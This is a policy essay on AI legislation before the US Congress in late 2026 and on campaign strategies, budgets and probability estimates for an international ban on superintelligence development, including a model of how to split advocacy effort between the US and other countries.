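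The FRONTIER Act is much milder, but Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) explains that it would let the Commerce Secretary suspend the development or internal use of a dangerous model as well as its release, whereas the EU's AI Act mostly covers models that reach the market. That power could matter for superintelligence. The bill applies to developers that train models using more than 10²⁶ operations, a hundred times the level at which MIRI's draft treaty would ban training.

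The House AI oversight bill was drawn from a broader proposal, the Great American AI Act (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). Two Republicans and a Democrat were among the bill's first supporters, but that alliance is now uncertain. The original text would stop states from adding their own rules on audits, transparency and incident reports. *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reports that Trahan has proposed letting stricter state laws stand. Lau and colleagues say she may go ahead without Obernolte. Her version would be stronger, but it would remove the single national standard that technology companies and the White House want most from federal legislation.

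None of the three bills had become law by early December. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found that none of those 11 had reached the House floor by mid-September. On 4 December AP reported that lawmakers still had no clear consensus on which ideas could become law. Any bill not passed before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

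The new majorities make a vote on the bills more likely, but Trump could still veto them, and the Cato Institute expects friction with a White House that prefers self-regulation. But Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which supports mandatory audits, told AP there was "real dealmaking potential". Signs of cooperation include a new House caucus on AI safety with members from both parties. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, which shows that the technology industry can lose badly in Congress even when few voters are paying attention.

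Senators moved faster on electricity. On 9 November they voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill that would change how the government grants permits and would protect other customers from the cost of powering data centers, according to Crowell & Moring. The bill would not limit what AI developers may train.

In November Congress also considered adding chip export restrictions to the annual defence bill, after reports that a suspected Chinese intelligence asset had been close to Nvidia's chief executive. One proposal would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China, and Lau and colleagues report that House leaders of both parties supported chip restrictions. This counts against step 3, since a foreign threat short of war put pressure on Washington. But that pressure pushed lawmakers to compete with China rather than seek an agreement with it.

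### Four ways to build support

ControlAI campaigns only on extinction, not on job losses or deepfakes, and counts a lawmaker's statement as a success only if it mentions extinction or preventing superintelligence. With $50 million a year, Miotti and colleagues would hire about 18 people to brief members of Congress, and think they could offer every member a meeting within three to six months. They would also buy around two billion advertising views in the United States. They might aim these at a small part of the population, because people may need to see a message seven to ten times to remember it. At the low end of their estimates, a tenth of American adults would each see about 30 advertisements.

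The advertisements would also recruit people to write to their representatives. ControlAI hopes for two million supporters within a year, and about 2% of its current subscribers respond to each appeal. At that rate, one appeal would produce 40,000 messages, or about 75 for each member of Congress. That would be enough for a congressional office to notice, particularly if the campaign concentrated on a few states, as ControlAI suggests.

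Americans' lack of interest in foreign affairs is not a great problem for this message, because it presents superintelligence as a danger to their own families, wherever someone builds it. The larger difficulty is getting a treaty from that awareness. Miotti and colleagues put the chance of an international ban at about 10% with $50 million a year and 30% with $500 million, and admit that these figures come mostly from gut feeling. They list six conditions:

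- The organisation keeps a good internal culture as it grows.
- Its advertising and other estimates hold up.
- It proves the approach at this scale and can keep raising money.
- Superintelligence becomes a top-ten issue in the United States and two or three other major countries.
- Governments act on a correct understanding of the danger.
- The major powers join the ban, or its members can deter those that don't.

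If the six were independent and equally likely, each would need a 68% chance for the combined chance of all six to be 10%. The fourth looks less likely than that, given how few voters name AI as their main concern. If its chance were 30%, the other five would each need about 80% to keep the combined chance at 10%.

The chance gained per dollar also falls as the budget grows. If ControlAI would have no chance without money, its first $50 million adds ten percentage points and the next $450 million adds twenty, so each additional dollar after the first $50 million adds, on average, less than a quarter as much.

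One reader objected that warnings about AI had already helped inspire the founding of OpenAI and Anthropic, and that politicians who learned how powerful AI could be would want it for themselves. ControlAI replied that entrepreneurs tend to respond by starting companies, while a democratic government should be more cautious because many people share in its decisions. It also argued that a superintelligence nobody can control would give its owner no power. That argument can persuade only politicians who accept that control would fail, and many in Washington expect the United States to control what it builds.

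A coalition around jobs, electricity bills and data centers would start with issues voters already notice. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* announced a walkout for 20 October 2026, with partners including a nurses' union, the Sunrise Movement and Public Citizen. Critics, including ControlAI, object that such coalitions settle for half-measures. Miotti and colleagues cite the environmental movement as a warning because, in their view, it became very prominent while opposing useful measures such as nuclear power. The Senate's electricity legislation may be one such half-measure.

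Organisers can reply that the nuclear freeze also united people with different motives, and avoided this problem by giving them all one demand. At least one politician has linked opposition to data centers with a demand to pause AI. William Lawrence, a newly elected House Democrat from Michigan, campaigned mainly against local data centers and also called for a pause in AI development, Crowell & Moring reports. But he is only one member of the House, and an American pause would still need China's agreement to become international.

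Persuading a few officials would make a mass movement unnecessary. Low public attention helps because it leaves officials free to act. A president could open talks, and the Commerce Department could change export rules, before most people had heard of either. Kreps and colleagues' work suggests that a few hawkish senators who understood AI could matter more than many activists in a treaty vote.

Sceptics point out that officials constantly meet people who believe their own cause is the most important in the world, and learn to ignore them. Policies that depend on a few people can also disappear when those people leave. But officials do react to specific dangers, as when the Commerce Department acted against Fable 5 three days after its release. After a worse incident, the government might use a plan that an official already has. Advocates would still need public support later to keep the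 next administration from dropping the policy.

The 2028 presidential primaries will help determine the next president, who can block almost every route to American action. Few primary voters will choose a candidate for wanting a treaty with China, so a candidate can promise one at little political risk. Primary voters are also more supportive of AI regulation than other voters. The campaigns will recruit advisers who may later work in the White House, so an early promise could affect who staffs the next administration.

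The main worry is that hardly anyone would choose a candidate because of AI, and that a candidate who did raise the issue would use it against the other party, making a shared concern partisan. Advocates of this approach reply that public attention can change very quickly, as it did at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, and that campaigners can approach candidates in both parties. The approach is also slow, because the winner of the 2028 presidential election will not take office until January 2029.

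### Dividing effort between the United States and other countries

ControlAI's 60% covers only advertising, while its critic's 90% covers the organisation's whole growth, so the two figures are not directly comparable. A simple calculation can still show when one split would be better than the other.

As before, let *U* stand for the United States acting and *S* for the success of an agreement. Assume, in the critic's favour, that success is impossible without the United States. All the figures are invented:

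1. With no campaign, P(*U*) is 5% and P(*S* | *U*) is 20%.
2. Each tenth of the campaign's effort spent in the United States adds 1.5 percentage points to P(*U*).
3. Each tenth spent abroad adds *g* points to P(*S* | *U*), by bringing in countries that the agreement needs.

If 60% of the effort goes to the United States and *g* is 2, P(*U*) is 14% and P(*S* | *U*) is 28%, so the chance of success is 0.14 × 0.28 = 3.9%. The table gives the result for other assumptions.

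| Effect of each tenth of effort spent abroad | 60% in the US | 90% in the US | 100% in the US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds 1 point to P(*S* given *U*) | 3.4% | 3.9% | 4.0% |
| Adds 2 points | 3.9% | 4.1% | 4.0% |
| Adds 2 points, and half a point to P(*U*) | 4.5% | 4.2% | 4.0% |
| Adds 4 points | 5.0% | 4.4% | 4.0% |

The critic is right if work abroad achieves little. If work abroad has no influence on Washington, 60% is better than 90% only when *g* is above 2.4. But even a small influence reverses the result in the second row, because a foreign example then raises both factors. The calculation also leaves out any chance of success without the United States, and including it would favour work abroad.

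Nobody has measured *g*. ControlAI's experience suggests that getting access to lawmakers takes less staff time abroad. One employee in Canada briefed 89 lawmakers in about half a year, while roughly one employee in the United States met 18 members of Congress in five months, as well as staff in over 90 congressional offices. The Canadian employee therefore reached about four times as many lawmakers a month. But a Canadian member of parliament cannot vote on an American treaty, and a briefing is only an early step toward changing government policy.

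The choice of countries probably matters more than the exact percentage. Miotti and colleagues prioritize the G7 because they believe campaigners can influence its governments democratically. The G7 includes Japan, but not the Netherlands, South Korea or Taiwan, whose companies control much of the chip supply chain. Persuading one of those three governments might do more for enforcement than persuading Italy's. China's participation would raise P(*S* | *U*) the most, but there is no obvious way to obtain it through advertisements and letters to lawmakers.

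The best division of money between Washington and work abroad may also change over the next few years. While Trump is president, a campaign can win over members of Congress and 2028 candidates, but it has little chance of getting a treaty signed before 2029. That makes work abroad more valuable for now, especially the slow process of agreeing on definitions and inspections that a new president could adopt. If a serious incident changed Trump's mind sooner, the same money would probably do more in Washington, where a treaty would need 67 Senate votes.
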